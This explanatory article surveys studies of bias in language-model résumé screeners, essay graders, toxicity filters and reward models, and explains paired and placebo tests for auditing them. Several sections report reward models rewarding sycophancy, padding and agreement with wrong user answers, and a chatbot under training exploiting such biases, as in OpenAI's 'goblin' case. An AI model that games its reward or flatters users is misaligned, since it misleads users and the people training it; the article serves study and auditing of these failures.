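In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether details left in a résumé after names are removed affect how language models judge applicants in Singapore. They collected 100 real job descriptions covering 20 occupations, none of which asked for a particular language or ethnicity. For each job, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one résumé for a slightly underqualified candidate, so that added details could raise the rating as well as lower it.

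The researchers then made 40 variants of each résumé by adding a final section with four lines: languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The variants represented men and women from four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and, in the study's term, Caucasian). Each of the eight combinations had five versions. One version for a Chinese man listed Mandarin, a robotics club, electronics repair and building custom PCs. One for a Malay woman listed Malay, an art club, handing out flyers for charity events, and fashion blogging, henna art and sewing. One for a Caucasian man might list a sailing club and wakeboarding. Each résumé also had a neutral version without the added section, which made 100 neutral résumés and 4,000 variants.

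All 18 models were prompted scorers, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the first test, each model compared a variant with the neutral résumé for the same job and chose the stronger candidate or declared a tie. The researchers ran every comparison twice, once in each order, and counted a tie as half a win. A model that ignored the extra section would give every group a win rate of 50%.

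The table shows the average win rates when the models gave only a verdict, with no explanation.

| Type of job | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male occupations | 59.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Mostly female occupations | 63.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Balanced occupations | 64.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |

Every group beat the neutral résumé, so the models tended to reward having the section at all. The differences between groups were smaller. When the researchers split the groups by sex, the gap between the best and worst of the resulting eight groups averaged 6.5 percentage points per model. The order of the groups was moderately to strongly consistent across models. Chinese men had an average rank of 1.32 out of 8, while the Indian groups came last, at around 6.6.

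In the second test, the models scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100. Tan and colleagues measured how often each group received the highest score given to any of the 41 résumés for a job. A model unaffected by the added details would give all 41 the same score, so every group would receive the highest score every time. On average, groups received it only about 30% of the time.

That figure makes the effect look larger than it is. If one résumé gets 86 and the other 40 get 85, all 40 have missed the top score. In most cases, a group's average score was within 2% of the model's overall average, which is less than 1.5 points on a typical score of 70. A difference that small would matter to an employer who interviews only the top scorers, but hardly at all to one who rejects the bottom half. The best group reached the top score 6.3 percentage points more often than the worst. Chinese men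 again had the best average rank (2.25), and Malay women had the worst (6.64).

The scoring prompt told the models to use the full range and be precise, which could have led them to score candidates differently without reason. The researchers repeated the test on four models without that instruction, and then with an instruction to give identical candidates identical scores. The gap between groups hardly changed, from 6.7 points with the original prompt to 6.4 in the first repeat and 6.1 in the second.

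Asking for a written rationale of two or three sentences before the answer did not reduce the average gap between groups, which rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring. The paper's abstract warns that explanations may amplify bias, but the evidence for that is weak. The gap grew for nine models and shrank for nine in the comparisons, and grew for ten and shrank for eight in the scoring, which is about what chance would produce.

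### Were the candidates equally qualified?

Tan and colleagues treat the added details as irrelevant to the jobs, so they count any difference in outcome as bias. They acknowledge that a robotics club might suggest technical interest, but reply that the ethnic groups ranked in much the same order for all three types of job, which would be odd if the models were rewarding a match with the work.

The groups in the study also differ in how many of their activities come with a position of responsibility, such as captain, president, sergeant or patrol leader. Seven of the ten Chinese versions have one, compared with three of the ten Caucasian versions, one of the ten Indian versions and none of the Malay ones. That is close to the order in which the groups finished. A model that gave credit for leadership and ignored ethnicity could still produce much of the same pattern, and many recruiters would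 think it reasonable to give credit for leadership.

A follow-up test avoids this problem by adding only the line about languages. The researchers repeated the comparisons with four models on 98 of the jobs. The languages assigned to Chinese candidates, usually English and Mandarin, won most often with all four models. The gap between the best and worst languages ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini. With GPT-5 mini, a résumé with the Chinese candidates' line beat an otherwise identical résumé 89% of the time. One line near the end of a document can decide most of a model's close comparisons, although this does not show that a hobby would do the same.

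Even here, Mandarin is arguably relevant to some of the jobs. None of them required it, but about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so a nurse or a waiter who speaks it may well be more useful. The preference for Mandarin speakers is harder to defend for a software engineer.

### What a résumé reveals without a name

Tan and colleagues asked models to guess each candidate's sex and ethnicity from the résumé, to check that the added details could serve as proxies. They report the results as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a group's members the model finds with the share of its guesses for that group that are right. With all four lines present, the models scored 0.911 to 0.980 for sex and 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity.

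The researchers also removed the lines one at a time. For two of Google's models, the scores for guessing sex were as follows.

| Lines on the résumé | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 0.472 | 0.237 |
| Languages | 0.474 | 0.246 |
| Languages and activities | 0.774 | 0.579 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.861 | 0.676 |
| All four, including hobbies | 0.980 | 0.911 |

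Languages revealed almost nothing about a person's sex. Hobbies added 0.12 for one model and 0.24 for the other, on top of what activities and volunteering had already revealed. They might have added more if they had come first, because a hobby such as Pilates adds less information about sex when a netball team has already been mentioned.

For ethnicity, by contrast, the languages line alone raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.130 to about 0.97. That left almost no room for the other lines to raise it further, but several of the hobbies, such as Carnatic singing or following Islamic content creators, would be strong clues to ethnicity if the languages were missing.

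People could also guess sex and ethnicity from résumés. Thirty-two professionals in Singapore, nearly all of them Chinese, each judged five résumés as the researchers revealed them line by line. Their scores rose from 0.42 to 0.96 for sex and from 0.20 to 1.00 for ethnicity.

The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, which are less common in real résumés, so these figures do not estimate how much an ordinary résumé reveals about the applicant. A model's ability to guess an applicant's sex does not show that the guess affected the score. The model might reward "building custom PCs" because computers sound useful, without inferring that the applicant is probably a man. If fewer women than men build PCs, women would be at a disadvantage either way.

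People's origin can show in how they express themselves as well as in the facts they list. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to rate transcripts of practice job interviews, 100 from India and 100 from Britain and Ireland. The researchers replaced names and places with placeholders, but the Indian transcripts still scored lower on all four measures, including hireability. The gap remained after they allowed for features such as vocabulary, sentence length and readability.

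But the two groups of speakers differed in more than nationality. The Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23 from one university, while half of the others were 30 or older, and all of those had English as their first language. Some may have given better answers because they had more experience to talk about. When Rao and colleagues changed only the names in the Indian transcripts, to suggest a different sex, caste or region, the scores did not change significantly. An employer who tested a scorer by swapping names could get the same reassuring result without learning how the scorer responds to hobbies.

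### How much of this is due to hobbies?

The Singapore study's results provide an indirect test of hobbies, although the study never changed the hobbies line alone. All ten Indian versions list the same languages, English and Tamil, and only one version differs within each of the Chinese and Malay groups. Any difference between the men's and women's results within these groups must therefore come almost entirely from activities, volunteering and hobbies.

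When the models gave scores, the men's résumés ranked above the women's in all four ethnic groups, by 0.79 to 1.15 places out of eight. The Caucasian and Indian women had more positions of responsibility than the men, so those positions do not explain the gap. But in the head-to-head comparisons, the Indian and Malay women ranked above the men. The same leisure details therefore seem to help or hurt depending on whether the model scores one résumé or chooses between two.

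They may also depend on the job. Chinese men ranked first with 15 of the 18 models in gender-balanced occupations and with 12 in mostly male ones, but with only 4 in mostly female ones such as nursing and preschool teaching. The models may be applying a stereotype about who does these jobs, or they may give less credit for a robotics club when the job is preschool teaching. Changing one hobby at a time across several jobs would help separate these explanations.

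None of these reports and experiments measures how a single hobby changes the ratings of a fine-tuned language model. Tan and colleagues changed three kinds of leisure detail at once, and Rivera and Tilcsik changed five lines in their applications to law firms. The closest case is the screener that treated baseball and softball differently. One word reportedly changed that trained system's score, but the evidence is a journalist's account of a lawyer's confidential findings.

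## Where has this been found in models that grade writing?

Researchers can study models that grade writing more closely than commercial résumé screeners, because many of the models and much of their training data are public. They have found irrelevant features that move scores in essay markers, comment-toxicity filters, and reward models. Length is the feature known for longest, and a longer text now gets a lower score in some cases where it would once have got a higher one.

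### Essay length

Computers have graded essays since the 1960s. Early programs measured simple features of the text, such as the variety of its vocabulary, and combined them with a formula fitted to human scores. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) cites a 2002 study of e-rater, an early commercial program, in which repeating sentences or whole paragraphs could raise an essay's score. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Ravindran and Choi that found a similar weakness in a scorer built on a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. When they added a second copy of each response to the first, scores rose by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

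Length works as a shortcut because it predicts human scores well. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a grader can do with length alone. The study used 1,199 school essays answering eight questions, from a public collection in which two people had scored each essay. For each question, its baseline gave the shortest essay the lowest possible score, the longest the highest, and the rest a score in proportion to their length.

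Like Rangel and Davalos, they measured agreement with the human scores by quadratic weighted kappa. Its formula is:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between paired scores) / (average squared difference if the scores were paired at random).

Suppose four essays have human scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a machine gives them 2, 2, 3 and 3. The squared differences are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so their average is 0.5. Pairing every human score with every machine score gives an average squared difference of 1.5, so κ is 1 − 0.5/1.5, or about 0.67. A machine that gave all four essays a 3 would get a κ of 0.

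The length baseline reached a kappa of 0.523, averaged over the eight questions. The best of four small language models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, reached 0.388, and the two human raters agreed with each other at 0.769. These were very small, prompted models, so the result doesn't show what larger models can do. It is more useful as a warning about kappa, because a grader can score above 0.5 on these essays using only their length.

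The small models seem to have given length less weight than the human raters did. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and scoring method, the model's score fell relative to the human score as essays got longer. One model with 1.5 billion parameters overrated the shortest quarter of the essays by 22% of the score range and underrated the longest quarter by 7%. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the students who write the most would be penalised the most. But a model that ignored length completely would produce the same pattern, because the human scores rise with length. Testing whether a scorer deducts points for length requires lengthening a text and scoring it again.

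### Changing an answer without improving it

Walsh and Ivan did this with a test of personal and professional skills. Students read about a situation, such as two friends who disagree about how to lead a group project, and write a few sentences about what they would do. The test does not measure spelling or sophisticated prose, so these are irrelevant features here, though they would be relevant on an English test.

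The scorer uses prompted GPT-5 models to detect particular features in an answer, such as a suggestion for resolving the conflict, and a regression fitted to human ratings to turn those features into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan built it with 26,571 answers from 910 students. They then altered 545 of the answers in various ways and scored them again.

| Change to the answer | Average score | Difference |
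|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Add a second copy of the whole answer | 2.82 | −0.29 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill under test | 3.09 | −0.02 |
| Add a restatement of the situation | 3.12 | +0.01 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 | +0.17 |
| Corrupt 10% of characters | 3.21 | +0.10 |
| Corrupt 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.13 |
| Corrupt 40% of characters | 2.24 | −0.87 |
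| Rewrite at a third-grade reading level | 2.89 | −0.22 |
| Rewrite at a college reading level | 3.22 | +0.11 |
| Move to another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.73 |
| Move to a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.42 |

Doubling an answer lowered its score, the opposite of what Ravindran and Choi found. Restating the situation made answers 77% longer on average but left the average score almost unchanged. Small differences in the table probably mean little, since it is hard to see how corrupting a tenth of the characters could improve an answer by 0.1 points.

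The last two rows show that the scorer responds to things that should matter, although 65% of the answers moved to a question on a different skill still scored above the minimum.

Walsh and Ivan describe the effect of reading level as very small or negligible for texts up to about six grades apart. The simplest and most complex versions are ten grades apart, and their average scores differ by 0.33 points, more than the effect of doubling the answer. Some of this gap could be due to lost content, because the simplest versions averaged 42 words and the most complex 49.

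The stock sentence, "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational ..." is the closest thing here to a hobby on a résumé. A student could memorise it and use it in almost any answer. It raised the average score by only 0.17 points, but it also narrowed the spread of scores, which suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones. The sentence arguably deserves some credit on a test of personal skills, though less if every student had learned it from the same website.

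Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and they studied only one scorer. Its design may explain much of its robustness. The regression uses only the features that the language models output, so it has little opportunity to learn that long answers get high ratings. A language model fine-tuned directly on the same ratings would process the whole text, and these results are weak evidence of what it would learn.

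### Identity words and dialect in toxicity scorers

Websites use toxicity scorers to decide which comments to hide or send to a moderator. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied one trained on rated comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It was an older kind of neural network, not a fine-tuned language model. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of comments overall, and the scorer gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements that contained it. Adding non-toxic text containing such words to the training data reduced the problem.

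*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that human raters labelled tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets. Scorers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to label these tweets offensive as other tweets. Raters were less likely to call such a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect. As with recruiters' tastes, more data from the same raters would not remove this bias.

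*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested general methods for removing bias from fine-tuned toxicity scorers and found that they had limited success. Correcting the labels worked better. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found the dialect problem in reward models too. They matched human preferences about 4 percentage points less often on texts in African American English than on texts in mainstream white English.

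### Flattery, jargon and vagueness in reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how reward models' scores are affected by five features common in chatbots' answers: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (here, agreeing with and flattering the user) and vagueness. The four fine-tuned reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same public collection of preference pairs.

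For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original answer, so that other effects of rewriting wouldn't distort the result. Three people then chose between the two versions of each answer, and the majority decided.

Across the five features, the reward models preferred the version with more of the feature in over 60% of pairs (the skew) and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% (the miscalibration).

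A high skew can match people's preferences. The models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, the highest skew reported, but people liked structure about as much, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. The models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They misjudged jargon despite having no overall preference for it. They chose the more technical answer in 47.5% of pairs, while people, who disliked jargon, chose it in only 20.9%. For both jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

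Three models that were prompted to score rather than fine-tuned for it (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) had similar problems. They chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers was structured, the human raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Training on these imbalances could lead a model to favour both features.

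They also calculated how strongly the amount of each feature correlated with the choice between two rewritten answers. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's. The difference in sign seems more important, because it means people slightly preferred answers with less of these features while the models preferred answers with more.

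Imbalances in the training data can't easily explain all of this. Length and vagueness had about the same link to people's choices in the training data as in the test, but the models still favoured both more than people did. The models may have acquired some of that preference in pretraining, or learned it from something else that goes with long or vague answers.

To reduce the biases, the researchers fine-tuned the models again on 500 to 1,000 new pairs of answers for each feature. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original choice as the correct one. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

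The averages hide large differences between the features. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with the 95% uncertainty range for miscalibration.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
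| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. Vagueness improved most, but that result rests on the least independent judgments, because the questions needed expert knowledge and the researchers themselves served as the three human judges. Miscalibration may have risen for structure and sycophancy, although both changes could be chance. In the new training pairs, the feature always appeared in the worse answer, which trains a model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. Before retraining, the models chose structured answers as often as people did and sycophantic answers somewhat less often, so penalizing either feature could only move them away from people's choices.

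Training against biases toward length, jargon and vagueness together also worked fairly well. The models then chose the longer answer 45.2% of the time, still more often than humans did (33.7%), and the more technical answer about 23% of the time, close to the human rate of 20.9%.

### When a padded answer loses to a wrong one

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured length bias without relying on people's taste. They had a small Llama model solve school arithmetic problems many times and kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words) to each. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A good reward model should prefer the correct solution, padded or not, to the incorrect one.

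The table shows how often five fine-tuned reward models did so.

| Reward model | Correct answer, normal length | Correct answer, padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at normal length. It appeared to do so when the right answers were longer only because it gave longer answers higher scores. The four newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. Some of the drop may instead come from mistakes introduced by the padding, since a small model was asked to double or triple the length of each solution. But such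 mistakes would have to be common to explain the AllenAI model's 25-point drop.

A developer could easily miss this reversal, because the newer models' scores still rose with length on RewardBench2, a standard collection of more varied questions and answers. The rank correlations ranged from 0.267 to 0.465, but longer answers there may be better ones. A developer who saw only those correlations might conclude that the models still overvalue length, and make the penalty worse by training them to favor length less.

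The researchers tested several other features:

- **Hedging.** Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer made the models choose it over a wrong answer less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average.
- **Agreement with the user.** On questions that a model otherwise got right, it preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user 24% to 63% of the time. The AllenAI model, one of the newer ones, did so 58% of the time.
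- **Position.** Accuracy depended on where the correct option stood in a list. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first over the last.
- **Style.** Scores correlated with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing, compared with that of other models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some of the writing models.

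Hedging is sometimes relevant, because an honest answer should express doubt when there is reason for it. The reward models mostly failed to distinguish justified hedging from unjustified hedging. On arithmetic questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a hedged wrong answer to a confident wrong answer only 0.7% of the time.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove some of these biases without retraining. For length, they averaged the model's final activations over padded answers, subtracted the average over normal ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p in the space of activations. Before the model computes its score from an answer's activations h, the method removes the part of h that lies along p:

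h′ = h − (p·h)p.

With this correction, the AllenAI model chose the padded correct answer 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, and its accuracy at normal length hardly changed. DeBERTa's accuracy on padded answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which is close to chance, as expected for a model that can't do the arithmetic.

The same method failed for agreement with the user. On arithmetic questions, the corrected AllenAI model endorsed users' wrong answers 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%. When the model had been wrong and the user right, it sided with the user only 27.6% of the time, down from 96.3%. Agreement with the user seems to share a direction with something the model depends on. Even when a correction succeeds, another bias can replace the one it removed. Researchers chose the features in both studies in advance, but automated searches can find others.

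### Why a reward model's shortcut matters more

People also learn, over time, to exploit models that mark essays. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes how people taking the Pearson Test of English memorise essays with blanks to fill in for each topic. Pearson trained a separate model to detect these templates. On 106 test essays, it caught 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and wrongly flagged none. Each new version of the detector caught more essays at first. Online advisers then noticed that "the algorithm had changed" and recommended new templates, and the detection rate fell over the following months.

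A reward model is open to exploitation from the start because it is used to train another model. The chatbot in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the reward model gives extra points for a feature, the chatbot will tend to produce more of it, whether or not it improves the answers. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes the chatbot as an adversary that actively exploits the reward model's weaknesses.

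A small reward bonus for a feature can have a large effect on a chatbot's answers. Developers commonly train the chatbot to maximise its reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the original model. If a feature adds b points to the reward and is unrelated to everything else the reward depends on, then at the optimum, training multiplies the odds that an answer has the feature by e^(b/β).

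If 1% of answers have the feature at first, b is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the odds of an answer having it rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. That takes them from 1:99 to about 1.5:1, so 60% of answers have the feature at the optimum. Actual training may stop well short of the optimum, but it still pushes the share up. If 1% of essays had the feature, an essay marker with the same bonus would misjudge only those essays, each by half a point, until students learned about the bonus.

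OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI later traced much of this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. One reward signal used in training was meant to encourage a nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this signal tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same task. OpenAI does not say whether the signal came from a fine-tuned reward model or a prompted one.

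The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks the habit also reinforced itself, because some of the model's answers became training examples for later fine-tuning. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Training of GPT-5.5 had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and that model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality.

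## How do you test whether a suspected feature moves the score?

When résumés that mention a hobby also differ in other ways from those that don't, simply comparing the two groups' average scores gives a misleading answer.

In the rowing example, rowers score 75 on average and other applicants score 43.75, a gap of about 31.3 points. But adding rowing to an otherwise unchanged résumé raises its score by only 21.6 points on average. That increase is midway between the effect for applicants with good evidence and the effect for those with weak evidence. The rest of the gap, nearly 10 points, exists because 65% of rowers have good evidence, compared with 46% of other applicants.

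For the same reason, rowers average 59 and the others 47.75 even under the scorer that ignores rowing.

An auditor could instead compare rowers with non-rowers who have similar degrees and work histories, but this adjusts only for recorded differences. If the auditor can submit texts to the scorer, changing only the hobby in a text is simpler.

### The paired test

The test starts with a set of texts like those the scorer will handle in practice, because the effect can depend on the texts. In the rowing example, deleting the hobby from the rowers' résumés would lower their scores by 20.1 points on average, while adding it to everyone else's would raise those scores by an average of 22.0.

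The auditor then makes two versions of each résumé, one with the feature and one without it. For a hobby, a short program can insert the same line in the same place every time. Broader edits are harder to interpret. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model write whole extracurricular sections to reflect a candidate's race and gender. This works for testing how a scorer treats groups, but a change in score could come from any line in the section.

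A third version contains a placebo edit, a change of similar size that should not matter, such as a different hobby or a neutral line of equal length. Suppose adding rowing raises scores by 3.0 points and adding gardening raises them by 2.4. Most of the increase then comes from having a hobbies line at all. This may have happened in the Singapore experiment, where every group's résumés did better than the neutral ones. Several placebo hobbies are better than one, because the scorer might happen to penalize gardening.

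After scoring all the versions with the same settings, the auditor computes

effect of rowing = average over résumés x of [ s(x with rowing) − s(x with placebo) ].

If the scorer can score the same text differently on different runs, each score should be the average of several runs. For n résumés whose score differences have mean m and standard deviation d, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is roughly m ± 1.96·d/√n. Reporting an interval of −0.2 to +0.3 points is more useful than saying that rowing had "no significant effect", because the interval also rules out a large average effect.

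Pairing makes the interval much narrower. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the scores of the two versions of a résumé have a correlation of 0.95. The differences within pairs then have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and 200 pairs give a margin of error of about 0.7 points. Comparing 200 résumés that have the line with 200 different résumés that lack it gives a margin of 2.9 points. The unpaired test would need 20 times as many résumés to match the paired test's precision.

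### What placebo edits reveal

Language models can change their ratings after edits that should make no difference. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented each candidate's record in five ways, including bullet points, paragraphs, polished prose and text garbled as if by file conversion. Automatic checks removed versions that changed the facts. Chen and Xiao then prompted six small open models to rate the résumés one at a time, and compared the scores of candidates for the same job.

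Llama-3.1-8B gave the stronger candidate the higher score 78.1% of the time, the most of the six models. Changing how both résumés were presented still altered the result in 29.6% of its comparisons and 41.4% of Mistral-7B's. These rates overstate how often a clear decision was reversed, because a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified candidates and a change from a tie to a win also counted.

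Without a placebo, an auditor could mistake a model's general sensitivity to edits for bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam questions to DeepSeek-R1, a prompted model. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, but paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%.

The placebo has to change about as much text as the edit under test. On one question about whether patients could look after themselves at home, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its decisions when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens and 14% when it altered 60%. Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. When they compared the edits with paraphrases of matching size, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and all five involved exaggerated, "colorful" language and the smaller of two models.

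Submitting the same text repeatedly is not an adequate placebo. In the repeated study, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the model's random variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 were indistinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase.

These null results are weaker than they look, for two reasons. First, a paraphrase can slightly alter the meaning and so change some answers itself, which can hide a real effect of the feature. Second, counting changed answers ignores the direction of the changes. Suppose adding rowing to 400 résumés turns 30 rejections into passes and 10 passes into rejections, while a placebo does 20 of each. Both edits change 40 decisions, but only rowing increases the number of passes.

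When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse, changing a biography to describe a woman consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor", by about 0.5. But it changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because the model usually favored one answer strongly. An auditor should therefore report both the average change in score, with its sign, and the number of changed decisions.

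The choice of placebo also determines what the test measures. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that prioritise emergency patients, included swapping two names from the same gender and race pool, such as "Keisha" and "Aaliyah". This swap shows how much any change of name matters. For hobbies, replacing rowing with sailing tests whether the scorer rewards rowing in particular. If that swap changes nothing but replacing rowing with football lowers the score, the scorer may be rewarding expensive sports in general.

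### When the scorer says yes or no

For a scorer that passes or rejects each résumé, McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the rowing version passes, and c the number in which only the placebo version passes. If rowing made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, so b and c should be similar. The test statistic is

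χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

If 30 of 400 pairs pass only with rowing and 10 pass only with the placebo, χ² is (30 − 10)²/(30 + 10) = 10. If rowing made no difference, the chance of a result at least this lopsided (the p-value) would be about 0.0016. Rowing raises the pass rate by an estimated 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 8 points.

The test has several versions. One subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it, which here gives a χ² of 9.03 and a p-value of 0.0027. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and found that the standard test and a variant called mid-p, which here gives a p-value of 0.0014, are better than the usual exact test. The standard formula is unreliable when there are few discordant pairs, so *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*,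 which uses McNemar's test to compare classifiers, switches to mid-p when there are fewer than 20.

A p-value of 0.0016 is convincing if rowing was the only feature tested. But an auditor who tests 50 features that have no effect, at the usual threshold of 0.05, should expect two or three false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/50 = 0.001, and the rowing result is above that. With 800 pairs and the same rates, the counts would be 60 and 20, χ² would be 20, and the p-value would be about 0.000008, well below the corrected threshold.

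The effect is the same size in both cases, so failing the stricter test at 400 pairs is not evidence that rowing has no effect on the score. If these were the true rates, a little under half of tests with 400 pairs would pass the stricter threshold, compared with about 90% of tests with 800. To save effort, the auditor could test all 50 features on 400 pairs and then retest the five most suspicious on new résumés, with a threshold of 0.01.

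In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used McNemar's test on a much larger scale. They gave each of 14 prompted models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively White. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, passed only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The 13 newer models showed either no clear gap or one that favoured Black names. Two of the gaps favouring Black names were no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction for 14 tests.

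Four pairs came from each job posting, so they are not fully independent. Gao and colleagues therefore recalculated their intervals by resampling whole postings, and their main conclusions held. The same precaution applies when an auditor makes several pairs from one résumé.

Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, 3.01 points, but it changed its decision on 3,643 pairs, 15% of the total. Most of those changes cancelled out because they went in opposite directions. Swapping one White name for another would show how many came from sensitivity to any change of name.

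### Teacher applications in Texas

Audits of hiring systems often use the adverse impact ratio, which is the share of one group that is selected divided by the share of another. If 20% of women and 25% of men pass, the ratio is 0.8. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a ratio of 0.8 or lower is a warning sign. New York City requires audits of hiring software that include a similar calculation.

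Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, compared this ratio with a paired test. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. They prompted GPT-3.5 to rate each applicant from 1 to 5. With a cut-off of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. With a cut-off of 4, White applicants passed more often, and with a cut-off of 3 there was almost no difference.

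According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, the ratios between groups' pass rates were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. One reason is that some groups were small, with about 80 Hispanic applicants and 312 White applicants. If exactly 20% of each group passed, the ratio would be 1, but its 95% interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.6. Because that range includes values below 0.8, an auditor couldn't tell whether the scorer met the four-fifths rule. Even a precise ratio would not show whether the scorer was biased or one group was better qualified.

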